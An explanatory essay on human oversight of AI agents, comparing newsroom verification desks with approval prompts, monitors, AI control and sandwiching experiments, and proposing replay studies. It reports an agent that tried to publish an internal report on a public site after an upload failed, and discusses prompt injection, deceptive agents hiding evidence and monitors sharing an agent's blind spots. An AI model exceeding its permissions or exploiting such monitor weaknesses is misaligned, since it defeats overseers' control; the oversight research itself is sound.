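*The New York Times* has used an agent with no approval prompts for individual steps, relying instead on reporters to check the results. On 30 January 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of records on Jeffrey Epstein, far more than any team could read. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the search agent the newspaper built in response.

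A reporter asks a question in plain English or just gives a person's name. The agent turns this into searches of the released files, the newspaper's archive and other outlets' headlines. It then writes a report that cites the documents and compares them with earlier coverage.

The searches only read records, so a bad search wastes time but damages nothing. The serious harm would come from publishing a false claim, and the newspaper requires human work before publication. It told reporters not to trust the agent's statistics and to treat its reports as fallible. They also had to verify every finding against the cited documents and add original reporting.

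Between the launch on 9 February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked the agent 4,500 questions. At least 20 of the resulting reports contributed to published stories. Most leads failed verification, and many of the abandoned ones concerned unproven allegations about living people.

The high failure rate suggests reporters did not simply approve whatever the agent found. But a lead can also fail because it is old or dull, and Nguyen and colleagues ran no controlled test, so nobody knows how many of the agent's errors the reporters caught.

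A reporter can check every document an agent cites and still not learn what the agent left out. To help reporters find new material, the newspaper's software labelled pages that seemed to repeat others, and the sample search that Nguyen and colleagues print excludes those pages. When they later tested the software, only about 28% of the pages labelled as duplicates were exact copies. Some of the others were the same page with different passages blacked out, so an excluded page could show a name that the other version concealed.

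## Which lessons carry over to fast-acting agents, and which do not?

Reporters who used the Epstein search agent could take days over a lead because it had no consequences until the newspaper published it, but a coding agent can delete a database in the time it takes to read the command. Speed is the most obvious difference between a verification desk and the supervision of agents, though other differences may matter more.

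### Speed and reversibility

One practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues about an agent that asks for permission every 10 seconds, which amounts to 360 requests an hour. With the clearest display that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers took about 33 seconds per request, so one person could review about 108 an hour. Most of a verification desk's methods, such as geolocating a video, phoning an uploader or rebuilding a colleague's work, take even longer.

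The two deadlines have different causes, however. An editor can't postpone a rival's story, but when an agent waits for permission, the user usually just has to wait longer. A developer could therefore remove the time pressure in most cases, though not when an agent is defending a network during an attack, for example. The findings about haste still apply to impatient users, who will tend to keep whichever answer is easiest, and in a permission prompt that is "approve".

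Desks and agents both mix steps that people can undo with steps they can't, although reversibility seems to separate the two even more sharply, since a desk can hold a story and publish it later, while an executed action has already had its effect. When Anthropic graded the harm in flagged coding sessions, overwriting a scratch file counted as 0 out of 10, deleting rows from a production database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10. On a desk, searching the wrong street wastes an hour, but airing a fabricated explosion can't be fully undone, because a correction never reaches everyone who saw it.

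The principle of putting the most careful check before the irreversible step carries over well to agents, but software has to find that step first. A desk has an advantage here because its staff know the irreversible step is publication, which an editor has to approve. An agent can reach an irreversible step through a normally harmless command. Inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The company's classifier blocked the attempt, and it now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

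### Rare errors and late answers

On a breaking story, fakes and mislabelled clips are common enough that journalists expect them. By contrast, if one agent action in 10,000 is seriously harmful and a user approves 100 actions a day, the user will see a harmful one about every 100 working days. None of the approval experiments tested people with harmful actions anywhere near that rare. If people pay less attention when problems are rare, as the difference between Anthropic's testers and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers suggests, results from a verification desk overstate how alert people would be when supervising a reliable agent.

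An agent's action is often easier to check than a video, because a developer can run the same command in a copy of the system and see what happens, while nobody can restage a filmed explosion. What the user wanted is harder to establish. In Anthropic's analysis of real sessions, an AI model graded both the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so the "true" answers were an AI's judgements. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers from experts to become harder to collect as AI improves. A verification desk's answers often come from new footage or an official admission, which don't depend on an AI's opinion. This is a good reason to study oversight at these desks, even though the answers arrive late.

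### Skill and responsibility

Newsrooms pay verification staff to doubt what they see, but the person who approves an agent's actions is usually its user, who wants the task finished and may not understand the commands. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers who looked for planted faults fixed more than three times as many as beginners did. Findings about journalists are therefore more likely to apply to professional reviewers, such as a company's security staff, than to someone whose agent is building an app in a language they can't read.

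How much accountability helps is less clear. Journalists answer publicly for their mistakes, and people who felt accountable checked more in the 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues. But the bonus that Jain and colleagues offered did not significantly improve fact-checking. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant effect from telling people they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning an AI well. That bonus depended on whether another AI became more accurate by imitating the person's questions, and nobody earned it. Small, indirect payments are a poor substitute for professional responsibility, so neither result rules out that accountability helps on a desk or in a company.

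### When the checker shares the agent's blind spots

Different detectors can miss the same fake, and this problem may be worse when one AI supervises another. An agent and its monitor are often both language models, sometimes from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. This agreement is higher between accurate models and between models that share a developer or an architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise, and that harder questions explained little of this trend.

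Suppose an agent tries something dangerous once in every 1,000 actions, and its monitor missed 10% of dangerous actions in tests. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, about one action in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. But if the monitor shares the misunderstanding that led the agent to act, it might miss 60% of dangerous actions, and six in 10,000 would get through. A handwritten test set would not reveal the difference.

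Using a different type of model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of AI judge, at marking work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. Passing cases from one judge to the other therefore helped little, which weakens the case for having a cheap monitor refer suspicious actions to an expensive one. Some of these errors may instead reflect disagreement among the human markers, so the true overlap could be smaller.

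Verification desks give agreement more weight when the evidence comes from different sources. This rule carries over to agents and matters more for them. It also applies to people, since Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same commands as its classifier.

### Who is doing the deceiving?

A forger who wants a fake video on air is usually outside the newsroom. The journalist's tools may give wrong results, but not deliberately misleading ones. Agents also face outside deceivers. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent reading it will follow them, for instance by sending private data to the attacker. A verification desk is a fairly close parallel, since in both cases hostile material arrives from outside and the AI is supposed to help its overseer deal with it.

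Some agents now resist these attacks well. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated screening. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automated review, 5.83% succeeded. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without the screening, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves.

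Many of a desk's methods are much weaker against an agent that deceives its own overseer. A journalist can phone the person who posted a clip, but an overseer who questions an agent gets answers from the system under suspicion. A desk can drop an uploader who lies and keep its other sources, whereas an overseer whose agent sabotages one task has reason to recheck everything the agent has done. A model may also undergo the same kind of check many times in training and use, which gives it more chances to learn what passes than most forgers have.

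The agent may choose which evidence its overseer sees. Researchers study this danger with consultancy, an experiment in which a single consultant argues for an answer to a less knowledgeable judge. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

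Evidence-only assistance is therefore less safe against a deceptive agent than it looked in the DeepMind study, because the agent could leave out the quotations that matter.

The nearest equivalent on a verification desk to an agent that lies is an official source with something to hide. Newsrooms deal with government spokespeople every week and rely on them for some evidence, so they can't just stop using them. After the Minneapolis shooting, reporters could contradict federal officials because bystanders had filmed it. For an agent, the counterpart to that video is a record the agent can't edit, such as a log that a separate system keeps. The lesson of checking claims against independent evidence carries over even if nobody can tell from an agent's explanations that it is lying.

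AI control is research on safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them. Bodkin and colleagues report that researchers are applying control techniques to running agents, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that the techniques make a potentially untrustworthy model safe to deploy. In one test of Anthropic's classifier, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, a hidden test set showed that it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. However, inserted attacks are easier to study than an agent that adapts to its monitor.

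An ordinary verification desk can test how journalists cope with deception by outsiders, but not by their own AI assistant. To study that, someone would have to make the assistant deceptive on purpose.

### Too little time or too little understanding?

The usual constraint on a verification desk is time. Once a colleague has matched a gate in a video with a gate in a satellite image, almost anyone can compare the two pictures and judge the match. Experience with queues and deadlines is therefore little help in deciding how to supervise work that is too difficult for anyone available to judge.

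Sandwiching is a way to study that problem while experts can still check the results. It uses an AI whose ability falls between that of ordinary people and experts. Bowman and colleagues took the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the AI without the experts' help, and stop when they think they have succeeded. The experts then assess the result. If it falls short, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because people will need one when no expert can check the result.

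The outcome of such an experiment can be expressed as

gap closed = (assisted score − unaided score) ÷ (expert score − unaided score).

In the story-reading task that Bowman and colleagues used, people scored 48.6% unaided and 76.8% with an AI assistant, while experts scored 93.5%. With the assistant, people closed 28.2 points of the 44.9-point gap with experts, or about 63%. On specialist exam questions, they closed about 55% of the gap, though the expert score of 90% is an estimate. Accepting the AI's best answers without any human judgement would have closed 41% of the gap on the stories and 26% on the exam questions.

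The story task is closer to a desk's work than the exam is. Educated adults can answer the questions if they have time to read the story, so the five-minute limit is what made the participants non-experts. Many of them asked the assistant for a quotation containing the answer, then looked for it in the text. The exam required specialist knowledge that extra time would not have supplied. A time limit can stand in for a lack of ability, but only if people would recognise the right evidence when they saw it.

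Real oversight is also harder than either task, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Even when the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the group was right on only 88% of the story questions and 81% of the exam questions.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the team's advantage may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the AI's answer to the rest. That strategy stops working once the AI can correctly answer every question its overseers can.

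For their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban that few participants could answer unaided. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, which initially got three of the four right. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the AI alone scored 75%. These figures imply that participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI was initially wrong, and the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 where it was initially right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had itself supported the right answer during the conversation.

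Reading arguments for both answers helped people when the AI was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people could research the AI's claims online. They became more confident in its answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. These experiments used models that are now very old, and stronger models would make even fewer errors that non-experts could correct.

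Sandwiching nevertheless offers a way to partly study the problem of ability at a desk. Sophie Bridgers, in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, describes DeepMind's fact-checking research as a kind of sandwich, with crowd workers below the AI and expert fact-checkers above it. A desk could provide the experts, such as a specialist with a whole day to assess what a junior colleague and an AI had concluded in ten minutes. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software, where a non-expert guides the AI and an expert judges how well the resulting document matches what the user wanted.

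The lessons stop carrying over once the AI surpasses the desk's best staff, because nobody can then judge whether the result is correct. The methods are also some way from routine use. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier AI lab uses a scalable-oversight protocol of this kind in production.

### Why did people help with facts but not with commands?

In one study, people improved on the AI's verdicts about uncertain facts, but in another, people approving commands added almost nothing to Anthropic's classifier. The two studies differed in nearly every way that could have affected the results.

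| | Fact verification | Command approval |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | People's verdicts counted only where the AI was unsure | People saw every permission prompt |
| Time per item | About two to four minutes | Not reported |
| Task | Research a sentence and rate it | Approve or reject a command |
| How often something was wrong | The AI was wrong on about 40% of the uncertain items | One dangerous command per session |
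| What people knew | Their job was to look for errors | They were in a coding study |

Routing gave the fact-checkers an advantage because it selected items on which the AI was weak. The gap remains large even among the software's mistakes alone. Unaided fact-checkers were right on 61.5% of the uncertain sentences that the AI got wrong, while testers stopped about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Routing may still account for some of that gap, because an AI's uncertain mistakes are probably easier to correct than its confident ones.

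Inattention also affects results differently in the two tasks. A fact-checker who guesses between "accurate" and "inaccurate" will be right about half the time, while a tester who approves everything without reading, which is also the quickest way to get on with the job, will catch nothing. Part of the difference between 61.5% and 5% may therefore reflect inattention rather than how well people judge when they try.

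The effects of time and alertness are hard to separate. The displays that took Hossain and colleagues' volunteers longer to read also contained more information, and the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than Anthropic's testers did. That danger is rare and clicking "approve" is easy seem the most likely explanations, but no study has changed one of these factors while holding the others constant.

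### What agent developers could borrow

Of the desk practices, holding by default has the strongest case for use with agents. *The New York Times* lost little by withholding doubtful images of Maduro, and an agent usually loses little by waiting before it deletes data or sends it outside a company. Anthropic already applies a strict version of this rule. Its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them must leave the automated mode or run the command themselves.

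A rule like this works only if it covers few actions, because users will probably turn the protection off if a developer holds too many. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

Reviewing plans more closely than steps also makes sense, because one decision can cover many actions and people can understand a plan more easily than a string of commands. Users already reject far more plans than permission requests, though not always for safety reasons. But agents depart from their plans. The agent tried to publish the internal report on a public site only after the upload failed, so no plan would have mentioned it. Plan review therefore needs software that compares each later step with what the user agreed to. No one has tested whether this combination prevents more harm than step-by-step approval.

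The case for showing evidence before a verdict is weaker, because the benefit faded with practice in the DeepMind study. Showing evidence first may still help when an action's effects are hard to see. Anthropic's classifier receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, which shows what the user would lose. A person could see the same information before any recommendation, and it should come from the project itself, not the agent's description of it.

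Independent confirmation takes a lot of time and effort, so it suits only the most serious actions. It also has to draw on a separate source of information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two people who watched the same automated system made as many errors as one. Before an agent pays a large invoice, for example, the company would learn more by phoning the supplier than by having a second employee read the same request.

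### If people check everything, why automate?

Felix Simon argues in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* that having a person validate every decision defeats the purpose of a technology whose main selling point is scale. He adds that tired or hurried journalists may approve what the AI produces without checking it. The newsroom would then spend staff time on review that gives it little protection.

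The cost depends on how much people review:

share of time saving lost = share reviewed × review time ÷ time saved per action.

If each action saves a minute and a review takes 33 seconds, checking every action uses up 55% of the time saved, while checking 5% of them uses up less than 3%. If each action saves only 20 seconds, checking every action takes longer than doing the work by hand.

Selective review answers the objection about cost, and Simon acknowledges that human oversight can be more or less frequent. But selective review makes safety depend on how well software chooses the 5% of actions that people review. If the dangerous actions are in the other 95%, nobody will see them. Some items also go unseen at verification desks, but desks have more chance to correct the result.

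People can also look for patterns across many outputs. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that people can't tell from one translated text whether a system uses male pronouns too often, but they can from 10,000. Reviewers could similarly check an agent's logs in bulk to see whether it keeps requesting more access than it needs. This kind of review finds repeated faults but comes too late to prevent a single catastrophic action, so it can only supplement a hold.

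*READY or Not* (2026) treats supervision as a limited resource and proposes reporting an agent's reliability together with its operating cost and the human oversight it required. This would make claims about automation easier to compare, since a 99% success rate means something different when a person checks every step than when a person checks one step in 50.

### What European law will require

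Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. Providers must also enable these people to stay alert to automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to trust the system's output automatically or too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

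The EU AI Act has a rule that resembles a newsroom's use of a second reader. When a remote biometric identification system, such as live facial recognition, identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

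Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, kept the article's wording but moved its start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

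An ordinary coding agent or a newsroom's deepfake detector will usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Where Article 14 does apply, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A person doesn't have to approve every action, so selective review may be enough. Jain and colleagues argue that effective oversight under the Article requires complementarity, but the Article does not explicitly require people and AI together to outperform the AI alone.

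The AI Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this duty will be difficult to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments also suggest that awareness may not be enough. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew the AI was sometimes wrong and still often followed its mistakes, and training about automation bias did not help Skitka's crews notice what the automation had failed to flag. A provider could warn every user about over-reliance and still sell a system that requests approval every 10 seconds.

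## How could a desk be run as an oversight experiment?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls human oversight effective if it makes harm from an AI system less likely and less severe. It warns that putting someone in charge may only create an illusion of control. Researchers could replay old breaking-news events to working journalists and measure how often the desk airs fakes or discards genuine evidence.

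### Measuring reliance

The experiment would need to measure whether journalists follow the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, not just how much they trust it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this kind of reliance, 20 of which used novices. They argue that measures of trust don't capture it and that researchers haven't agreed on measures that do.

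According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some studies report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, while others combine them into a sum or a ratio. If a new display makes journalists reject ten fewer correct verdicts and accept ten more wrong ones, the sum stays the same even though the desk may air more fakes.

It is clearer to report accuracy separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong, and to compare both with journalists who judged the same items without AI. Jain and colleagues took this approach to over-reliance, which as a formula is

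over-reliance = error rate with AI − error rate without AI, on items the AI got wrong.

Suppose journalists working alone misjudge 30% of these items, and those who see the AI's wrong verdict misjudge 45%. The AI has added 15 percentage points of error, but Swaroop and colleagues would score over-reliance as 45% because they count every agreement with a wrong answer. Under-reliance is the share of items that journalists still misjudge when the AI is right. If that share is 12%, and journalists working alone misjudge 30% of the same items, the AI has prevented 18 percentage points of error.

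*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes an alternative in which people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, and over-reliance is counted only when someone switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. This method records when individuals change their minds, but it can't measure reliance when the first answer already matches the AI's. Asking for a first answer can also change how much people rely on the advice. Using a comparison group that works without the AI avoids both problems but requires more participants.

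Researchers would also need to record the time to each decision and the share of items held, because a journalist could avoid airing fakes by holding everything. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, which would penalise a desk for sensible caution. In a replay, journalists could instead choose to use, hold or reject each item and rate from 1 to 7 how likely it is to be genuine. The rating would show what they believed about the items they held.

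### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A journalist can catch more fakes by getting better at recognising them or just by flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how people detect AI errors. It uses the hit rate, which here is the share of fakes that a journalist flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine items flagged:

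d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A higher d′ means a better ability to tell fakes from genuine items, and a higher c means less willingness to flag anything.

In the invented example below, a tight deadline cuts the hit rate from 80% to 60%. The drop could come from poorer judgement or from greater reluctance to flag, and only the false-alarm rate can distinguish the two.

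| | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | d′ | c | Cost if a miss counts 5 | Cost if errors count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Deadline, poorer judgement | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Deadline, more reluctance | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

The last two columns show cost-weighted error, which takes account of how common fakes are and how much each mistake matters. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain how to combine these factors with signal detection. For a desk, the average cost per item is

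(share fake × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (share genuine × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) + (share held × cost of a hold).

The table assumes that 20% of items are fake, nobody holds any items, and a false alarm carries a penalty of 1. The reluctant journalist does better than the one with no deadline if a miss carries the same penalty, but worse if the penalty for a miss is five times as large. Editors should therefore set the penalties before they see any results.

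Researchers who don't count false alarms can mistake suspicion for skill. Bad News is an online game meant to help players recognise misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of earlier experiments in which, with two exceptions, players became more sceptical of all news but no better at telling true from false. AI can also cause false alarms. In an experiment reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people raised more false alarms when the computer's prompts were wrong than when they had no prompts. A replay therefore needs genuine clips that the AI wrongly labels as fake, as well as fakes that it misses.

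The experiment also needs enough false alarms to measure. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that if people raise almost none at the start of a long session, the false-alarm rate can hardly fall. Researchers then can't tell whether a falling hit rate reflects poorer judgement or more reluctance to raise an alarm.

### The replay

Each journalist would work through a queue from an archived event. The queue would contain 30 seeded items, which are test cases with known answers, among routine posts that a journalist can dismiss in seconds. Maps, satellite images and search results would have to date from before the moment being replayed. Otherwise, a reverse image search would turn up the published fact-check.

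| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Deadline | 3 or 10 minutes per seeded item |
| Assistance | Evidence only, or a verdict with its confidence |
| AI error rate | One seeded item in five, or two in five |
| People alone | One group without AI at each deadline |
| AI alone | The AI's verdicts on every item, with no person |

This gives eight groups with AI and two without. The group with ten-minute deadlines could work for five hours, so everyone would take a break each hour. Otherwise, tiredness might be mistaken for an effect of the deadline.

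The AI's mistakes should be real, since invented ones may be easier or harder to notice. Researchers could run the AI on a large archive and then choose items so that it is wrong on the required share of them. Items the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, so the unaided groups need to judge them too.

Every clip should appear in every condition, with different people seeing it in each. Otherwise, a difference between conditions may only mean that some clips were easier to judge. In one of the two exceptions in the Bad News reanalysis, an experiment with 1,002 people in India, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and they seemed to get better at telling true headlines from false ones. When Seabrooke and colleagues had 150 Indian participants play the game and swapped the sets for about half of them, the improvement disappeared, so the second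 set may just have been easier.

A separate group could work a normal shift with seeded items spread evenly through it, so researchers could compare the first hour with the last. Fatigue may begin well within the first hour, though. A newsletter from the security research centre CASRA (2018) cites a study in which airport screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

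Some journalists should also return a month later to judge new items, because practice removed the benefit of evidence-only assistance in the DeepMind study. Researchers would compare these journalists' new results only with their own earlier ones, so that dropouts didn't distort the comparison.

### How many journalists would it take?

Suppose researchers want to know whether the shorter deadline raises the share of wrong AI verdicts that journalists follow from 40% to 50%. The number of independent judgements they need at each deadline is

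n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5] ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 sets the experiment's power, the chance of detecting the increase if it is real, to 80%. Only items the AI got wrong count towards the 385. If the AI errs on one item in five, each deadline needs 385 ÷ 0.2 = 1,925 items.

The judgements aren't independent, however, because someone who follows one wrong verdict is more likely to follow the next, as Swaroop and colleagues found. The required number grows by a factor of

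1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of wrong verdicts each person sees and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. With six wrong verdicts each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2. Each deadline then needs 770 judgements of wrong verdicts, which means 3,850 items and 129 journalists. Showing each person 12 wrong verdicts instead of six would reduce the number of journalists only to 103, because extra judgements from the same person add less information.

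Researchers would need 258 journalists to test both deadlines, more than four times the staff of BBC Verify. They could divide the same 258 people among the eight groups with AI to test the average effect of each factor. But they would need about four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size when testing whether haste does more damage with verdicts than with evidence. Subtracting the extra mistakes that haste causes in people without AI would require a similar increase.

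The experiment would need far fewer journalists if each worked under both deadlines on separate visits, with half starting on the shorter one. Stable differences between people would then cancel out, reducing the requirement to 385 × (1 − 0.2) = 308 judgements per deadline, or 52 journalists. This assumes that haste affects everyone about equally and that its effects don't carry over to the next visit. Swaroop and colleagues found that people kept hurrying after the timers disappeared within a single session, but a gap of a week or more between visits might prevent this. Several newsrooms together could probably supply 52 people, which makes this the most practical design for a first experiment.

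By comparison, a study with only 24 journalists, like the one that used role-playing scenarios, would have about a 14% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, assuming 12 journalists at each deadline and six wrong verdicts per person. It would have an 80% chance only if the rise were from 40% to about 71%. Having all 24 work under both deadlines would increase the chance of detecting the smaller rise to about 48%. A study of that size is better suited to learning how journalists use a tool than to measuring how often it misleads them.

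These calculations also treat clips as interchangeable. If six clips fooled everyone, that would be weak evidence about other clips, so the archive needs many events, and the analysis has to allow for differences between clips as well as between people.

### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded items to test baggage screeners for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a US system that randomly showed screeners fictional weapons and recorded their responses. In the version now common at airports, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener presses a button to report it, the system immediately reveals that the object was a test.

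*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) is the largest study, covering about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compares the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, and those who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests. Seeded items can therefore measure a skill that people use in real work.

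Scores for individuals need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues use a measure of reliability that runs from 0, when differences between people's scores are pure chance, to 1, when they are all real. They recommend at least 0.7 for a rough comparison and 0.8 or more for decisions about someone's job. The formula for a test *k* times as long is

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability].

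In the first half-year, 93 projected images gave a reliability of 0.7, so 30 would have given only about 0.43. If journalists vary about as much as screeners do, a replay with 30 seeded items could compare deadlines or displays across a group but would grade individual staff poorly.

Some projected images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, give the example of a bomb that appears to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. About one image in six had a visible flaw. Threats that lined up oddly with the rest of the bag were easier to spot, and without them the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The difference is small, but fakes made for a newsroom test could share a more obvious style, so fakes that circulated during the archived event would be safer.

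Airports also seed threats to make them less rare, because people are more likely to miss rare targets. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study added them to 2.9% of bags. Seeding may keep screeners alert, but it can also make a test overstate how well people would do if almost every item were harmless.

Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′, because the system didn't separate false alarms from bags that screeners had rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid. A desk would have the same problem if it recorded only the decision. Editors reject genuine clips because they are gruesome, dull or legally risky, so journalists would need to give a reason for each rejection.

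### Famous events, disputed answers and watched staff

Journalists may remember how a big story turned out. In the experiment that was the other exception in the Bad News reanalysis, the true headlines had received so much coverage that many participants already knew they were true, and ratings started close to the maximum. Researchers running a replay should therefore use obscure events or footage from another region, and ask participants afterwards whether they recognised anything. The AI may also have learned the answer in training, so the events should be more recent than its training data.

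Some items are never settled by later evidence. At least two specialists who haven't seen the participants' decisions could label each item genuine, false or unresolved. Unresolved items can't count towards accuracy, but they can show whether journalists hold back material when the evidence is weak. Without them, the test would contain only solved cases, which are probably easier than a desk's usual work. The specialists should also note what a careful journalist could have known at the time, because a reasonable decision may turn out to be wrong.

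People may also work more carefully when they know someone is testing them. The airport screeners knew about the projected images and detected a larger share of them than of the smuggled items, although unrealistic images may explain some of that gap. A newsroom could tell staff that seeded items will appear over several weeks without saying which ones. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and doing the same in a newsroom would make journalists more wary of the test. Keeping individual results from managers would help, and each person would check too few seeded items for those results to be reliable anyway.

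### Why not plant fakes in live news?

A live test would be more realistic, but a planted fake could get on air. Even if it didn't, a journalist might spend an hour checking it during a real emergency or phone a witness who had just seen someone die. In Anthropic's study, approving a planted command was harmless, but a planted video could spread once a journalist forwarded it to a colleague.

Replay avoids these risks, and researchers can tell participants at the end of the session which items were fake. Telling them after each item, as airports do, would train them and so change the behaviour being measured.

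Shadow running comes closer to live work. A second group of journalists, working with or without AI, judges the same incoming items as the desk, but the desk's decisions stand. The researchers don't have to plant fakes, because real ones arrive anyway. The main drawbacks are the cost of extra staff and the wait for answers. The researchers should also require the second group to warn the desk immediately if it discovers that the desk is about to air a fake. The group's judgement would still count, because the researchers would already have recorded it.

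### An agent that acts unless someone stops it

The replay could also test faster oversight. An AI agent would work through the archived queue and announce each action in advance, such as posting a clip to the live page with the caption "confirmed". The journalist would have 15 seconds to stop it. The test would run in a sealed copy of the newsroom's software that can't publish.

Another group would see the same actions for the same 15 seconds, but the agent would go ahead only if the journalist approved. If a journalist looks away, the action goes ahead in the first group but not in the second. Nothing else differs between the groups, so comparing them would show how much the default matters. The researchers would count the harmful and harmless actions that each group stopped, and would also run an automated monitor alone on the same actions.

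They could also vary how rare harmful actions are. If one action in 50 is harmful, a journalist who supervises 300 actions in 75 minutes sees six harmful ones. At one in 10,000, seeing six would take about 250 hours. The experiment could therefore test whether people stop a smaller share of harmful actions at one in 50 than at one in five, but it couldn't make harmful actions as rare as they are when people supervise a reliable agent.

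Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. The software could help show which was missing by leaving the stop button active for a minute after each action. A late press would show that the journalist had recognised the problem but run out of time, so a longer countdown might help. If journalists never pressed the button, more time alone probably wouldn't be enough, and they might need better evidence about what the agent was about to do.
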